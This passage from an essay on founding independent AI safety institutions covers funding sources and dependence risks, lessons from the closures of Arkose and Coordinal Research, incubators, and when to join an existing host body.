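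Philanthropists can fund work that no company or agency wants, so they are the natural funders for critics and investigators. The main danger is that this work then depends on a few people's judgement. Arkose, for example, was a nonprofit that used one-to-one calls to draw experienced machine-learning specialists into safety research. *Arkose is closing* reports that the organisation spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement. It shut down after applying to every major funder in its area and mostly receiving little or no explanation for the refusals.

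The funders may have had good reasons. Only 52% of the people Arkose called gave feedback, so about 126 of the 311 are known to have found the call useful in this way. Saying so right after a call is also weak evidence that it changed someone's career. Either way, Arkose's users didn't pay for the service, so their approval couldn't keep it open. A founder in the same position should ask a funder early what result would justify the next grant.

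Paying customers make a founder less dependent on donors, but there may be very few such customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, advises companies in this position to charge more, because a customer with no alternative is unlikely to leave. That is good business advice, but it carries a risk for an auditor. An audit firm whose only customers are six frontier developers paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if it offended one of them and that developer left.

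Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* is more hopeful. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helped the internet economy grow by making it trustworthy. The comparison works best for products that protect the buyer, such as software that stops an AI agent leaking a bank's data. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* worried that seeking venture capital would produce ideas that appeal to investors but do nothing for safety.

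A mix of funding sources is usually safest. The anaesthetists' foundation took money from a professional society and from equipment makers, so neither could close it alone by withdrawing support. A founder might use a grant to develop an inspection method and charge for inspections later, while keeping enough donated money to continue if an angry customer leaves.

### What happened to recent start-ups

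Coordinal Research wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and Coordinal's software would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. The company came out of Catalyze's incubator, failed to win grants in early 2025, and then raised $125,000 from an investor. The founder parted ways with two business partners within about four months. In February 2026 a friend tried the product and couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and the founder wound the company down.

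One cause was that AI developers and big software projects kept building the same things faster. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made an early version of Coordinal's software redundant. Rapid progress in language models had also contributed to the failure of an earlier company. Elverlin's *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* describes that company's plan to automate office work with GPT-3 and collect data for safety research in return.

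Independent institutions are less exposed to this kind of competition, because a developer can build its own research tools but can't be its own outside investigator, however good its models become. Some of an institution's work is still vulnerable. A founder who spends a year writing software to analyse logs may find that next year's models do the analysis better, so the year would be better spent earning access to the logs.

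Coordinal also suffered from having just enough money to continue. After computing costs, $125,000 wouldn't have paid two people in the San Francisco area for more than about six months, and the founder kept stopping work to raise money. The company got its best technical results in its last few months, using about $30,000 of computing. Its founder regretted not producing them sooner, since they were easier to show funders than an unfinished product. A founder of an inspection body could spend the first grant on one real inspection before building a website or writing a complete manual.

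Incubators can help with introductions, legal work and choosing a partner. Besides Catalyze and Constellation, *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends programmes such as Halcyon Futures, Seldon Lab and Entrepreneur First. Coordinal failed despite taking part in two programmes, so joining one doesn't replace adequate funding or a product that people can use. Many incubators begin with promising people and help them find an idea. Atlas Computing instead looks for problems that nobody owns, then recruits an expert to lead the work. This approach seems better suited to creating missing institutions.

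### When to join an existing body

Some people who notice a gap should take the idea to an existing organisation. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding, because a founder has few mentors to defer to and may never get clear evidence that a decision was wrong. The commenter couldn't easily think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced founder, though someone else reasonably asked whether Apollo Research had one at the start. Another commenter advised against starting a fifth company to evaluate models and suggested looking for work that everyone else is neglecting.

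The main argument for founding a new organisation rather than joining an existing one is that an existing employer could often hire somebody nearly as good, whereas the new organisation might never exist without its founder. This argument holds only if no existing body would take on the function when asked. A founder can find out by offering to do the work at existing bodies.

Several of these institutions began inside a host organization. NASA ran aviation's reporting system, Carnegie Mellon housed the first computer emergency team, and NTI supported the DNA-screening project for years before IBBIS became independent. A host can provide lawyers, a payroll and a reputation from the first day. Coordinal spent much of its time on these or could not get them. AI specialists who want to coordinate warnings about flaws could do so at CERT/CC, and people who want to improve audit standards could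 join AVERI.

A host is unsuitable if the new body may one day have to criticise it. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation for this reason, and an AI accident investigator shouldn't belong to a developer or to a standards body that developers control. Even a suitable host can change its priorities, so the founder should agree with it at the start that the new body may leave with its name, staff and records.
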